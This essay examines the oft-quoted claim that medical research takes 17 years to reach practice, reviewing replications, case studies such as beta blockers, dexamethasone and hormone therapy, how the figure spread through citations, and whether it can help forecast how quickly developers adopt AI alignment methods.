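Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, repeated the 2000 paper's method for cancer in the United States. They kept the 50 percent threshold and looked for practices with a landmark study, a guideline and data on use. No cancer treatments qualified, largely because the evidence and guidelines changed before anyone could track how far the earlier advice had spread. The five practices that did qualify are all for prevention or screening.

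| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Half use | Years from study to half use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 13 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV co-testing | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 14 |

HPV is the human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical and other cancers. Co-testing means testing for the virus alongside the usual Pap smear.

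The average of the five times is 15.4 years. Khan and colleagues round this to 15 and call it a marginal improvement on 17. But they did not count the time papers spent at the journal. Without that time, the figure in the 2000 paper is 15.6 years, so the improvement is about two months. Khan's team also averaged times instead of speeds. Averaging times for the original nine procedures would give 20.2 years. Samples of five and nine are too small to settle whether medicine now adopts research faster.

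Khan's team improved on the earlier method by using observed rates instead of assuming a straight line. For mammography, though, the assumption worked well, because Balas and Boren's line, starting in 1982, reached half use late in 1992, the same year as in the survey data. Nearly all of the difference between Balas and Boren's 10.7 years and Khan's 21 comes from the choice of trial.

Khan's study shared other weaknesses with the earlier work. The team could only use practices with data, and all five had already passed the threshold. They left out lung cancer screening, which had a recent guideline and a rate of use below 5 percent. Because screening had not yet reached the threshold, it should have been treated as a censored case, and including it that way could only have lengthened the typical lag.

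The 13-year figure for smoking advice is a maximum, because the data begin in 1992. That year, 51.2 percent of smokers who had seen a doctor in the past year said the doctor had advised them to quit. The share may have passed half long before then, and some doctors surely gave the advice before 1979. The guideline came out in 1996, so it could not have persuaded the doctors who were already giving the advice in 1992.

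There were no national figures on co-testing in the recommended age group, so Khan's team relied on studies from Minnesota and Maryland. A 2015 national survey suggests a much lower rate. It found that 81 percent of women aged 21 to 65 had had a Pap smear within three years, and only a third of those reported an HPV test with it, or about 27 percent of all the women. The true rate was probably higher, because the survey included women too young for co-testing and 17 percent did not know whether they had had the test. Still, if co-testing did not reach half nationally until 2022, the average for the five practices would again be 17 years.

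The date the vaccine reached 50 percent use also depends on the data source. In 2018, a government survey put use among adolescents at 51.1 percent, but health plan records put it at 29.8 percent, so by that measure the vaccine had not yet reached half. Four of the vaccine's 14 years passed before the US regulator approved it, and during that time doctors could not have given it to patients outside a trial.

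The 1993 trial of bowel cancer screening evaluated a stool test, but the 2008 screening rate also counts people who had a camera examination of the bowel, which guidelines had added based on other evidence. The national figure also combines groups with very different lags. Screening reached half of non-Hispanic white Americans in 2005, 12 years after the trial, half of Black Americans in 2008, after 15 years, and half of Hispanic Americans in 2018, after 25 years.

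### Beta blockers from 1982 to 2007

Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are one of the few treatments whose spread researchers can follow almost to universal use. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, an American trial of a beta blocker enrolled 3,837 heart attack patients and ended early because the drug was saving lives. The investigators published the results in 1982. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health care quality, reports that 7.2 percent of patients on the drug died, compared with 9.8 percent of those not on it.

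Doctors were slow to respond. *Beta blocker use in the treatment of community hospital patients* reports on two Milwaukee hospitals eight years later. Elizabeth Bradley of Yale and her colleagues followed 682 hospitals through the late 1990s. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) summarized their study in *Despite overall national improvement in beta-blocker use after heart attack*. The last figure comes from MDedge, a medical news site.

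| Date | Patients | Share prescribed a beta blocker |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 to June 1991 | 444 patients at two Milwaukee hospitals | 29% |
| April 1996 | Patients at 682 US hospitals | about 46% |
| September 1999 | Patients at the same hospitals | more than 68% |
| 2006 | Privately insured patients over 35 | 98% |

If use rose steadily between the second and third rows, it passed 50 percent around the end of 1996, almost 15 years after the trial appeared. On the straight line in the 2000 paper, use reached that point in 1994. Use reached 90 percent between the last two rows, 17 to 24 years after the trial. The lag for this one treatment is therefore about 15 years if measured to 50 percent use, and 24 years if measured to nearly universal use. These dates are rough because the patients differ from row to row, and the insured ones may have been easier to treat.

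In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which evaluates American health plans, began reporting how many heart attack patients received a prescription within seven days of leaving the hospital. It retired the measure on May 8, 2007. Thomas Lee explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the measure was "simply no longer needed", as quoted in the blog post *Three for the Road* (2007).

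The National Quality Forum credits measurement for this increase. The timing fits, since use rose by about 3 percentage points a year between the Milwaukee figure and 1996 and by about 6 a year afterward. But an S-curve is also steepest around the halfway point, so growth might have sped up anyway. The change in use also varied widely by hospital, from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 35.7 between the first and second halves of Bradley's study, and much of that variation remained unexplained.

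Prescribing at discharge is also an easy standard to meet, because a patient who stops taking the pills a month later still counts. When the committee retired that measure, it switched to one based on whether patients are still taking the drug after six months. In Sweden, *Pharmacological treatment after a first myocardial infarction in Sweden* (2026) found that 68 percent of patients filled a prescription after a first heart attack between 2006 and 2022. Use declined after the first two years, and some of that decline may be appropriate because the evidence for the drug has weakened.

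The 1982 trial took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Myocardial Infarction* (Cataldo Miranda, Gasevic and colleagues, 2025) reviews the trials since then and concludes that the benefit has become less clear, especially for patients whose hearts still pump normally. Guidelines now disagree about who should take the drug. The share of patients who should take it may therefore already have been falling when doctors reached near-universal use.

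### Dexamethasone in the summer of 2020

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised against steroids because of evidence from earlier coronaviruses.

The British RECOVERY trial reversed that advice. According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, investigators at 176 hospitals began enrolling patients on March 19, 2020, and compared dexamethasone with usual care in 6,425 of them. They announced the result on June 16, 89 days after enrollment began. The same day, British guidelines recommended steroids for patients on oxygen.

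*Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) examined what treatment patients received at 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5 percent of those on oxygen got a steroid. The researchers' fitted trend line jumped from 29 to 49 percent at the announcement. Use kept rising until October and stood at 75 to 80 percent in January 2021. By the 2000 paper's threshold, the lag was therefore only weeks.

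Practice changed almost as fast in other countries. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) describes data from 720 sites in 49 countries, where steroid use among patients on oxygen rose from 25–30 percent early in the pandemic to about 70 percent by May 2021. At 22 hospitals run by UPMC, an American health system, doctors changed their practice around the time the first results appeared online. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports that steroid use did not increase further when the results were later published in a journal. Balas and Boren's 1.1 years for submission and printing did not apply in this case because doctors acted before journal publication.

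Steroid use was already at 27.5 percent before the announcement, whereas the 2000 paper assumes that use starts at zero. Some of those early patients were presumably in the trial itself. Prescribing also did not fully match the trial's findings. Among patients with no record of needing oxygen, 15.3 percent received steroids after the announcement, although RECOVERY had raised the possibility that the drug harms such patients. Among patients with moderate or severe disease, 87.5 percent of those under 50 received a steroid, compared with 70.3 percent of those aged 80 or older. Närhi and colleagues could not tell how much of that gap was due to sound judgment about frail patients.

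### Hormone therapy after July 2002

Doctors can also drop a treatment quickly. Millions of American women were taking hormones after menopause in July 2002, when the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, reported that estrogen combined with a progestin raised the risk of breast cancer, stroke and blood clots.

*Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* compiles the prescribing data. Within three months, the monthly prescription rate in one large database fell by a quarter, from 12.5 to 9.4 percent. Prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, fell by 66 percent, and those for Premarin, which contains only estrogen, fell by 33 percent. In surveys of doctors' offices and hospitals, hormone prescriptions fell from 26.5 million in 2001 to 16.9 million in 2003.

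The decline continued for years. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimates that 26.9 percent of postmenopausal American women used hormone therapy in 1999 and 4.7 percent in 2020. *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea* (2026) reports that use also fell in Australia, Britain, Spain and Canada.

Counting only from 2002 makes the response look a little faster than it was, because an earlier trial, HERS, appeared in 1998. In Marin County, California, *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* found that use of combined therapy among white women aged 50 and over was flat from 1995 to 1998. Use fell by 14 percent between HERS and 2001, then by 57.3 percent between 2002 and the survey of 2006 and 2007. If HERS is taken as the landmark trial, doctors and patients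 appear to have hesitated for four years.

### Measuring speed with FAST

These cases use different starting points, thresholds and groups of patients, which makes them hard to compare. Enola Proctor of Washington University in St. Louis and five colleagues published the *FAST* framework to bring some order to such measurements. (The letters stand for Framework to Assess Speed of Translation.)

The framework asks researchers to state whose perspective they are using, since people wait for different things. In Proctor's slides on *FAST*, a clinician wants to know how long a new method takes to learn, a patient how long until it is available, and an insurer how long until it recovers its money. It also asks them to name the outcome or stage they are timing and the observation period. They might measure the months until a given share of clinics adopt a program, or the growth in adoption between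 six months and a year. The second measure can show that a program started well and then stalled, which a single lag would not show.

*Enhancing Impact* quotes a definition by Proctor's group that starts the count at a recommendation based on usable evidence, such as a guideline. That choice alone would halve Khan's result. The five practices took an average of 7.8 years to go from first guideline to half use, with smoking advice counted as minus four years because it reached half use four years before its first guideline. The shorter figure is a fairer test of how well health systems carry out recommendations, but it leaves out any time that guideline panels waste.

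FAST also groups possible influences on speed into features of the treatment, the people adopting it, the setting and the methods used to spread it. It lists factors to examine but does not predict how long a given treatment will take to be adopted, and Proctor leaves open what speed is best.

### What the fast cases had in common

*Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* (Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey, 2026) used FAST to compare two innovations for the same patients. Multiple sclerosis is a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, and up to a tenth of cases begin in childhood. Drugs that slow the disease have spread quickly. They received US approval an average of 1.13 years after their trials were published and were in wide use within five years of approval.

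Programs that prepare teenagers to move to adult clinics have spread slowly, though guidelines recommend them. A survey of ten American clinics found that practices varied and often departed from the recommendations. The article doesn't report rates of use over time, so we can't use it to calculate how long the programs take to reach half use.

A neurologist can decide to prescribe a drug, start with one patient and see on a brain scan whether it is working, and insurers usually pay for it. But a transition program needs two clinics to cooperate, and often nobody is in charge of it. Its benefits mostly appear after the patient has left the children's clinic, so that clinic does the work without seeing the result. After leaving, these young people may lose access to the drugs that reached them so quickly.

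Dexamethasone fits the same pattern, since hospitals already had it, doctors knew how to use it, and a single prescriber could act immediately. Stopping hormone therapy was even easier because it needed no equipment or training and a woman could do it without her doctor. Cancer screening has to reach healthy people repeatedly and depends on insurance and enough staff to do the tests.

Beta blockers took almost 15 years to reach half of the patients, compared with weeks for dexamethasone, even though they were familiar pills that one doctor could prescribe and a large randomized trial had shown that they saved lives. The benefit was also about the same size as dexamethasone's. Deaths fell by 2.6 percentage points in the beta blocker trial and by 2.8 in RECOVERY, although over very different periods.

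The pandemic was an emergency in which doctors had no other drug proven to save lives, and British guidelines changed on the day of the result. In the earlier case, according to the National Quality Forum, many doctors felt it was wrong to slow the heart of someone recovering from a heart attack. News also traveled more slowly in 1982. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but a handful of cases chosen because they were fast or slow cannot show which one did.

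Practice also changed quickly without good evidence. American hospitals were giving hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to almost half of their COVID-19 patients in March 2020, before any large trial had produced results. Remdesivir, an antiviral, reached about 35 percent of patients by October. A large World Health Organization trial then found that remdesivir had no effect on deaths or length of stay, but use of the drug kept rising, to about 45 percent in December. Doctors had some reason to continue because an earlier trial had found faster recovery, but the newer result does not seem to have slowed them down.

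### When delay protects patients

Doctors took up hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 quickly and dropped it almost as quickly. In March 2020, the share of patients who received it ranged from about 30 percent in South Korea to 85 percent in Spain. By May, when the World Health Organization halted its own trial of the drug over safety concerns, use in the United States had fallen to about 7 percent. Use dropped to 3 or 4 percent after the RECOVERY trial found no benefit.

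Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who had recovered from Covid-19, followed a similar course. About 30 percent of American hospital patients with the disease received it in November 2020. The RECOVERY trial reported in January 2021 that it did not prevent deaths, and its use fell rapidly after March.

Early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine also made it harder to find out which treatments worked. Glasziou and colleagues cite a count of more than 254 trials of the drug. These trials competed with tests of other drugs for money and patients.

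RECOVERY's early comparisons give a rough idea of the odds that a treatment adopted before its trial result would prove worthwhile. They included dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin and a combination of two HIV drugs. Only dexamethasone turned out to be worth recommending, so a hospital that adopted all four in March would have been right about one. Waiting for the result would have meant withholding dexamethasone from some patients for three months, and at RECOVERY's rate one more patient would have died for every 36 who went without it. That harm was serious, but small compared with the harm of never finding out which treatments worked. Patients could also enter the trial in the meantime.

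Waiting to adopt a treatment makes sense when it has a real chance of being useless or harmful and someone is using the time to test it. *So what?* (2025), an article on the impact of implementation research, generally argues for speed but makes a similar exception. Waiting would have made sense for hormone therapy in the 1990s. Like lidocaine, it had become common before large trials had tested its long-term effects on patients' health.

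Changing practice quickly can also do harm. The women in the hormone trial were 63 years old on average, and many were more than a decade past menopause. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* describes the later argument that the benefits may exceed the risks for younger women close to menopause, who are also most likely to want relief from hot flashes. Many of these younger women stopped treatment too. Prescriptions for estrogen alone fell by a third, although the July 2002 result concerned the combination. With a slower response, doctors might have distinguished the women at risk from those who could benefit.

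Proctor's slides include an example of the opposite danger, acting too slowly. In a model of COVID-19 restrictions, acting one week later raised deaths from 482 to 1,304, and acting two weeks later raised them to 3,292. Because infections multiply, each day of delay adds more deaths than the day before, which is not true of delays in adopting most treatments.

Waiting has much less benefit after a good trial. Suppose that 1,000 heart attack patients in 1990 all qualified for a beta blocker and received it at the Milwaukee rate. Then 710 would have gone without the drug, and at the death rates in the 1982 trial, about 18 of them would have died for lack of it. Reviewers today raise doubts about beta blockers because hospitals have changed how they treat heart attacks, but doctors in 1990 did not foresee those changes and hold back for that reason.

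## How the figure spread after 2001 and why it is still quoted

Balas and Boren's article appeared in a yearbook for specialists in medical computing, where few doctors or officials would have seen it. A year later the figure reached a much larger audience through the Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), which called for redesigning American health care. The Institute, now the National Academy of Medicine, advised the US government, and its earlier report on deaths from medical errors had made headlines.

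### Two versions in one report

The Institute of Medicine committee used Balas and Boren's 2000 paper twice in its report and described it differently each time. In the executive summary, it wrote that knowledge from randomized trials takes "an average of about 17 years" to enter practice. In chapter 6, it put the lag between "the discovery of more efficacious forms of treatment" and routine care at about 15 to 20 years. Balas and Boren give no range, and a treatment can be discovered many years before the trial that proves it works. The executive summary is closer to the paper, but the committee doesn't mention in either passage that the count stops when half of the patients receive the treatment.

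Soon after giving the 17-year estimate, the committee called for investment in "a more effective infrastructure" for applying knowledge. It also asked Congress for an innovation fund and suggested committing about $1 billion over three to five years. The 17-year estimate was only a small part of its case, since the committee had also found more than 70 publications from the previous decade that documented poor care.

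Some readers later credited the Institute with the research itself. In *17 years for new medical practices to be adopted* (2013), the patient advocate e-Patient Dave described his search for the source. He couldn't find the full text online and worked from an emailed scan. He mistook the yearbook, produced by the German publisher Schattauer, for an Institute of Medicine publication. A reader then pointed him to an essay that said a 2003 Institute report had "found" the 17-year average. The essay also cited a 2001 article by Balas, which led back to the 2000 paper.

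### From one JAMA article to another

In *Practice-Based Research*, published in JAMA in 2007, Westfall, Mold and Fagnan wrote that it takes "an estimated average of 17 years for only 14% of new scientific discoveries" to enter everyday practice. They cited Balas and Boren's 2000 paper, in which the losses start with finished clinical studies rather than discoveries. The 2007 wording also suggests that 14 percent have arrived by year 17 and that the rest may still arrive later, whereas in Balas and Boren's diagram the other 86 percent have dropped out long before then.

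Green's articles of 2008 and 2014 popularized a slightly different wording about turning 14 percent of research to the benefit of patients. In the second article, he called this the "most frequently quoted statistic" on the gap between researchers and practitioners. He also moved the end point, describing the last step as the time practitioners take to apply "100%" of recommended practices. His reference for the figure leads to a different article that Balas published in 2000, a meta-analysis of reminders for doctors.

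By April 2023 the claim had become a JAMA headline, *It Takes an Average of 17 Years for Evidence to Change Practice*, which omitted the word "estimated". The article was about implementation science, the study of how to get proven practices into routine use. It evidently reached people new to the field, including Bellard, who writes in *Implementation may be science but alas* (2023) of first hearing about implementation science from this article after more than forty years in health care.

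### How the meaning changed

Less prominent articles altered the claim in other ways. They include *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* (2019), which reviews ways to keep programs going; *The triple win* (2022), which promotes implementation science to industry; and *Barriers and enablers to general practitioner referral of older adults* (2025), which is about hearing care.

| Year | Source | Start | End | What the 17 years is |
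|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Balas and Boren | Submission of a clinical study | Half of eligible patients treated | An average |
| 2001 | Institute of Medicine, summary | Knowledge from randomized trials | Practice | An average |
| 2001 | Institute of Medicine, chapter 6 | Discovery of a better treatment | Routine patient care | Inside a range of 15 to 20 |
| 2007 | Westfall and colleagues | "New scientific discoveries" | Day-to-day practice | An estimated average |
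| 2014 | Green | Original clinical research | All recommended practices applied | The time for 14% of research |
| 2019 | *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* | "Evidence-based research outcomes" | Real-world settings | A "current" estimate |
| 2022 | *The triple win* | Publication of evidence | Routine clinical settings | A maximum ("up to 17 years") |
| 2025 | *Barriers and enablers to general practitioner referral of older adults* | A proposed evidence-based practice | Routine clinical care | A "median reported delay" |

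Balas and Boren themselves called the 17 years an average, although Morris and colleagues noted in their table that the figure came from adding studies together. Later writers introduced "up to", which is wrong because some treatments must take longer if 17 years is an average, and "median", which is wrong because Balas and Boren reported no median. Calling the estimate "current" in 2019 was also hard to justify, since the latest rate of use behind it dates from 1998.

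The two biggest changes make medicine look faster than the original did. If the 17 years start in the laboratory, they must also cover the animal studies and human trials. For therapies that win approval, the median time from first animal study to approval is 10 years, which would leave only seven for doctors to take up the treatment. Moving the end to full use has a similar effect, because on Balas and Boren's straight line, reaching every patient takes 32 years from submission. People kept the number at 17 while applying it to a longer and longer process, which suggests that they weren't deliberately exaggerating the delay.

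A few changes go the other way. A post on a BMJ blog counts the 17 years from "established clinical knowledge". Evidence usually becomes established only after other researchers have confirmed and reviewed it, so this version implies an even slower system than the 2000 paper does.

The 14 percent figure has been less stable. Bellard repeats an estimate from the JAMA feature that one in five interventions reaches routine care. The 2025 review of hearing care puts the share of practices that never reach it at 50 to 80 percent, so 20 to 50 percent do. These are shares of treatments or practices, while the original 14 percent was a share of studies.

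### An audit of recent citations

By April 2025, the 2000 paper had 2,237 citations in PubMed, the US government's database of medical articles. To see how researchers use it today, Thomson and colleagues examined the 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited it. Of these, 77 (57 percent) cited it to support the 17-year figure, and another 28 cited it to support the general point that implementation takes too long. The audit missed articles that cite Westfall, Green or the Institute of Medicine for the figure instead, so it probably understates how often people use the claim.

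Thomson's team gives four arguments for dropping the figure. The first is that the 2000 paper does not support it, because the paper describes lags that vary with the specialty and the definition of practice. But Balas and Boren explicitly state an average of 17 years in that paper, so people who cite them for that figure are quoting them correctly.

The problem is how Balas and Boren calculated the figure. Thomson's team treats the 17 years and the 15.6 years as separate findings, which makes the figure look better supported than it is, as if two analyses had reached similar answers. There was only one analysis, and the team could have made a stronger case by saying so.

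They also argue that evidence from before the iPhone and Facebook can't describe health care today. Since 2000, researchers have developed dozens of frameworks for planning changes in care, and Canada has begun paying for researchers to work inside its health systems. These changes are a good reason to measure the lag again, but they don't show that patients now get treatments sooner. In Khan and colleagues' small sample of five cancer practices, the average lag was almost the same as in the 2000 paper, and three of the five reached 50% use in 2008 or later.

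They also argue that nobody knows how fast adoption should be. Building trust and finding local supporters takes time, but it may help programs last longer. Adoption is also often slower in poor or mistrustful communities, where rushing could do harm. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that all 17 years are wasted, but it has less force for a cheap drug that is known to save lives. We can think that too few of the Milwaukee heart attack patients were getting beta blockers in 1990 without knowing the ideal speed of adoption.

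Finally, they think that the figure hides how complicated and political it is to change health care, and that the field now has a more interesting story to tell. This is mostly advice about how to introduce a paper. A complicated process can still have a measurable length. They propose replacing the figure with a quotation from Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to share in the benefits of science. Article 27 is a good reason to care about delays, but a health minister could not use it to tell whether they are getting shorter.

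### Why people keep using it

One explanation is that the figure helps people ask for money. Westfall and colleagues wanted more funding for research in ordinary doctors' offices, and two of the three disclosed receiving money for it. Thomson and colleagues noticed that funders and research teams use the gap to justify their work. Their example is the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which helps pay the salaries of two of these three critics. *Closing the research-practice gap*, a news item from Washington University in St. Louis, gives a lag of 15 to 17 years, "delaying health gains for an entire generation". It describes an argument for implementation science at a time of pressure on federal funding.

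People selling or promoting technology can use the figure too. In April 2026 Alper and colleagues opened their study plan with it. Alper owns Computable Publishing, which makes software that converts medical evidence into a form computers can process. The foundation behind the study hopes that evidence in this form will reach doctors sooner. Alper and colleagues also question the estimate and plan to measure part of the lag themselves. Thomson and colleagues also quote a 2024 article about training with a large language model, in which the lag is "currently estimated to be approximately 17 years".

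People who propose different remedies can all cite the 17-year figure because it does not identify a cause of the delay. The Institute of Medicine wanted better information systems, Green wanted researchers to ask questions that matter more to practitioners, E-Patient Dave wanted patients to know what care they should be getting, and Bellard recommended big data and AI.

Plenty of evidence shows that people use the figure this way, but it doesn't prove that this is why the figure has lasted. The closest evidence comes from a study of another medical claim. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the belief that beta amyloid, a protein found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in a disease called inclusion body myositis. He mapped the citations among 242 papers and found that some distorted the evidence. He found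 the same distortions in grant documents he obtained through a freedom of information request, sometimes in the case for funding.

Greenberg describes three distortions. In citation bias, authors neglected papers that weakened the belief. In amplification, authors with no data on the question repeated the belief. In invention, a hypothesis came to be treated as fact through citation alone.

The 17-year figure is clearly a case of amplification. Very few researchers have measured how long research takes to reach actual use, but 105 of the 135 articles in the audit cited the 2000 paper for the figure or for the slowness of implementation. Some versions of the figure are also cases of invention, such as the "median reported delay", which presents an extrapolation as a measurement.

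The evidence for citation bias is weaker. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* gives a clear example of such bias in research on surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. Among 51 follow-up studies that often cited one another, an article questioning the operation received only two citations. In contrast, authors who write about the 17 years do cite the 2011 review, the best-known critique, though they sometimes still treat the figure as sound. For example, *Physiotherapists' perceptions of challenges facing evidence-based practice* (2020) mentions the review and the weaknesses of the data, then discusses how to shorten "the 17-year gap".

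*Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (2019) describes a similar problem with other entrenched claims, where authors cite a critical article as if it supported the claim. The title of the 2011 review, which begins with "The answer is 17 years", probably made the problem worse for the 17-year figure.

Some authors seem to have taken the claim from other people's articles without reading the original. The 2020 article on physiotherapists introduces it as "the most frequently quoted statistic on the gap between researchers and practitioners", nearly the same phrase Green used in 2014. The BMJ blog post calls it an "oft-repeated" fact and links to a Google search for it. These examples don't show how common such copying is.

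*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) shows how someone could find out. The researchers linked thousands of documents that repeat two statistics about irrigation and calculated how many chains of citations ended in a document that didn't contain the claim or gave no source for it. In a similar study of the 17 years, many chains would end in a real calculation, so the results might make the figure look better supported than it is.

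The 2000 paper used to be hard to get, which probably contributed to the confusion over who did the research, as it did for e-Patient Dave. That difficulty explains less now that the publisher, Thieme, has the full text on its website, and researchers still cite the paper for the figure.

The lack of a replacement better explains why the figure is still quoted. In 2013 e-Patient Dave asked readers for an update, apparently unaware of the review published two years earlier, which would not have given him a new number anyway. *Surgical implementation gap* (2022), a study of how surgical trials affected practice in England, concludes that "we have no such simple message" to replace the 17 years. A range such as 0 to 49 years from publication to guideline is hard to use in an introduction. Khan and colleagues produced a newer average of about 15 years, but it did not displace the old one. The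 range of 15 to 17 years in the Washington University article probably combines the two.

People probably still quote the figure mainly because it is useful and nothing has replaced it, since both reasons apply even to someone who has read the 2000 paper and knows its faults. This is a judgment, as nobody seems to have asked authors why they cite the figure.

### The case for keeping it

Bellard gives the usual defense of the figure. People dispute it, but "whatever the actual number is, it is much too long".

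The evidence supports a more careful reading of the 17-year figure, which is that a good trial often does not change practice for a decade or more. Ordinary corrections to Balas and Boren's calculation give about 14 to 21 years, and Khan and colleagues found times of 13 to 21 years. Beta blockers took almost 15 years to reach half of the patients. Most of these cases are American and concern prevention, but nothing in them suggests that such practices usually take only two or three years to be adopted.

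Some evidence of slow or incomplete uptake does not depend on any estimate of the lag. Westfall and colleagues cite a large 2003 study of American health care, which found that patients received only about half of the recommended care. The study can't show how long patients had been waiting, but it is a better source than the seventeen-year figure for the claim that many people miss out on proven treatments.

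This defense works only if the figure is used as a rough reminder. The figure can't show that a new program has shortened the lag, because that requires a measured starting point for the same treatment. It also doesn't show that the whole delay is "much too long", as Bellard assumes. In the English study, surgeons and professional bodies had usually considered a trial's results even when practice did not follow them, and they often had plausible reasons for not following them, such as conflicting evidence from other trials. The figure also can't be used to predict how quickly practice will change in an emergency, as the rapid spread of dexamethasone showed.

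The 17-year figure is also a poor argument for acting before guidelines change. *Guidelines are not evidence*, a June 2026 commentary on KevinMD, complains that research from other specialties, including laboratory work on cells, takes years to reach guidelines, and then repeats the 17-year average. But Balas and Boren excluded laboratory work from their count, and they estimated that 9.3 of the 17 years come after the evidence has reached reviews and textbooks. The recent German cancer guidelines also show that the wait for a recommendation can be much shorter than 17 years.

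## What the estimate can tell a forecaster of alignment uptake

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI model pursue what its developers and users intend, or to check whether it does. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long such methods take to get from a research paper into the models people use, so a forecaster might borrow the 17 years from medicine.

Using the seventeen-year estimate to predict alignment uptake would be reference-class forecasting, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). His team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up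 taking eight years.

The useful record in this history gives both the share of teams that gave up and the time the others took. A forecast of uptake for alignment methods also needs both numbers.

### Is medicine similar enough?

The most useful lesson from medicine is that good evidence does not spread by itself. Even after a convincing trial, beta blockers took almost 15 years to reach half of American heart attack patients. An alignment researcher who publishes a strong result and waits for developers to notice could also see slow uptake. The incentives may even be worse in alignment, because a method that makes a model slower or more expensive costs its developer money, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

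The main argument against the comparison is that medical practice changes only when many thousands of doctors and patients decide to change it, whereas a handful of companies could put an alignment method into most of the AI models in wide use.

Some evidence suggests that the time to adoption depends heavily on the setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI that diagnoses as well as people do in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. Most alignment methods go through none of those steps, so an estimate based on medicine would include delays that AI developers don't face.

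A reference class that looks much closer than medicine can also fail. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, extrapolates from how fast Americans took up earlier technologies. For a technology released in 2022, the trend implied a median adoption time of about 10 years, give or take a few depending on the threshold. Just under two years after ChatGPT's release, 10 percent of Americans were using it every week, and about six months later 30 percent were. ChatGPT needed only a web browser, so perhaps the forecast should have started from free websites, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

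### Choosing the event

Before choosing any reference class, a forecaster has to say what would count as adoption. "Developers will adopt interpretability" is too vague to forecast, because interpretability is a whole field of research into what happens inside models. The forecast needs a particular method, a starting date (usually the first public paper) and one of several possible end points:

- **First production use:** one developer uses the method in a model or monitoring system that serves customers.
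- **Use by all leading developers:** every company on a list drawn up in advance does so.
- **Use on most deployed models:** this also requires deciding whether to count models, users or conversations, since a few popular models handle much of the traffic while thousands of modified ones circulate freely.

A forecaster could ask whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will state publicly by December 31, 2028 that it used debate, a method described below, to train a released model.

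The gap between the first end point and the second can be short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also followed OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, with similar models. But every competitor wanted these abilities, and a method that only makes a model safer might spread differently.

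A forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones will skip them and pull ahead. The argument is theoretical and uses no adoption data, and its conclusion would not apply to a method that also makes models more useful. But if it is right about even some methods, one developer could start using such a method within months while some leading developers might never use it. A forecast of first use would then be a poor guide to safety.

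### Separating the chance from the wait

Once the event is fixed, a simple formula keeps the two numbers apart:

F(t) = p(1 − 2^(−t/m))

F(t) is the chance that developers adopt a method within t years of its publication, p is the chance that they ever adopt it, and m is the median wait for the methods they do adopt. Half of those methods come into use in the first m years, half of the remainder in the next m years, and so on, so 2^(−t/m) is the share of them not yet in use after t years.

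In one possible world, developers adopt only 30 percent of alignment methods, after a median wait of 2 years. In another, they eventually adopt every method, after a median wait of 17 years.

| Years since publication | Adopted if p = 0.3 and m = 2 | Adopted if p = 1 and m = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 18% |
| 8 | 28% | 28% |
| 17 | 30% | 50% |
| 34 | 30% | 75% |

With 20 methods to study, a forecaster would expect to find about five in use at year 5 in the first world and about four in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference. By the usual statistical standards, the forecaster would need roughly 300 methods to tell the two worlds apart from a single count at year 5. At year 8, even 300 would not help, because the two curves cross there.

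Exact dates of adoption add some information. In the first world, 61 percent of the adoptions in the first five years happen within the first two, compared with 42 percent in the second world. But this difference is also hard to detect with only four or five adoptions.

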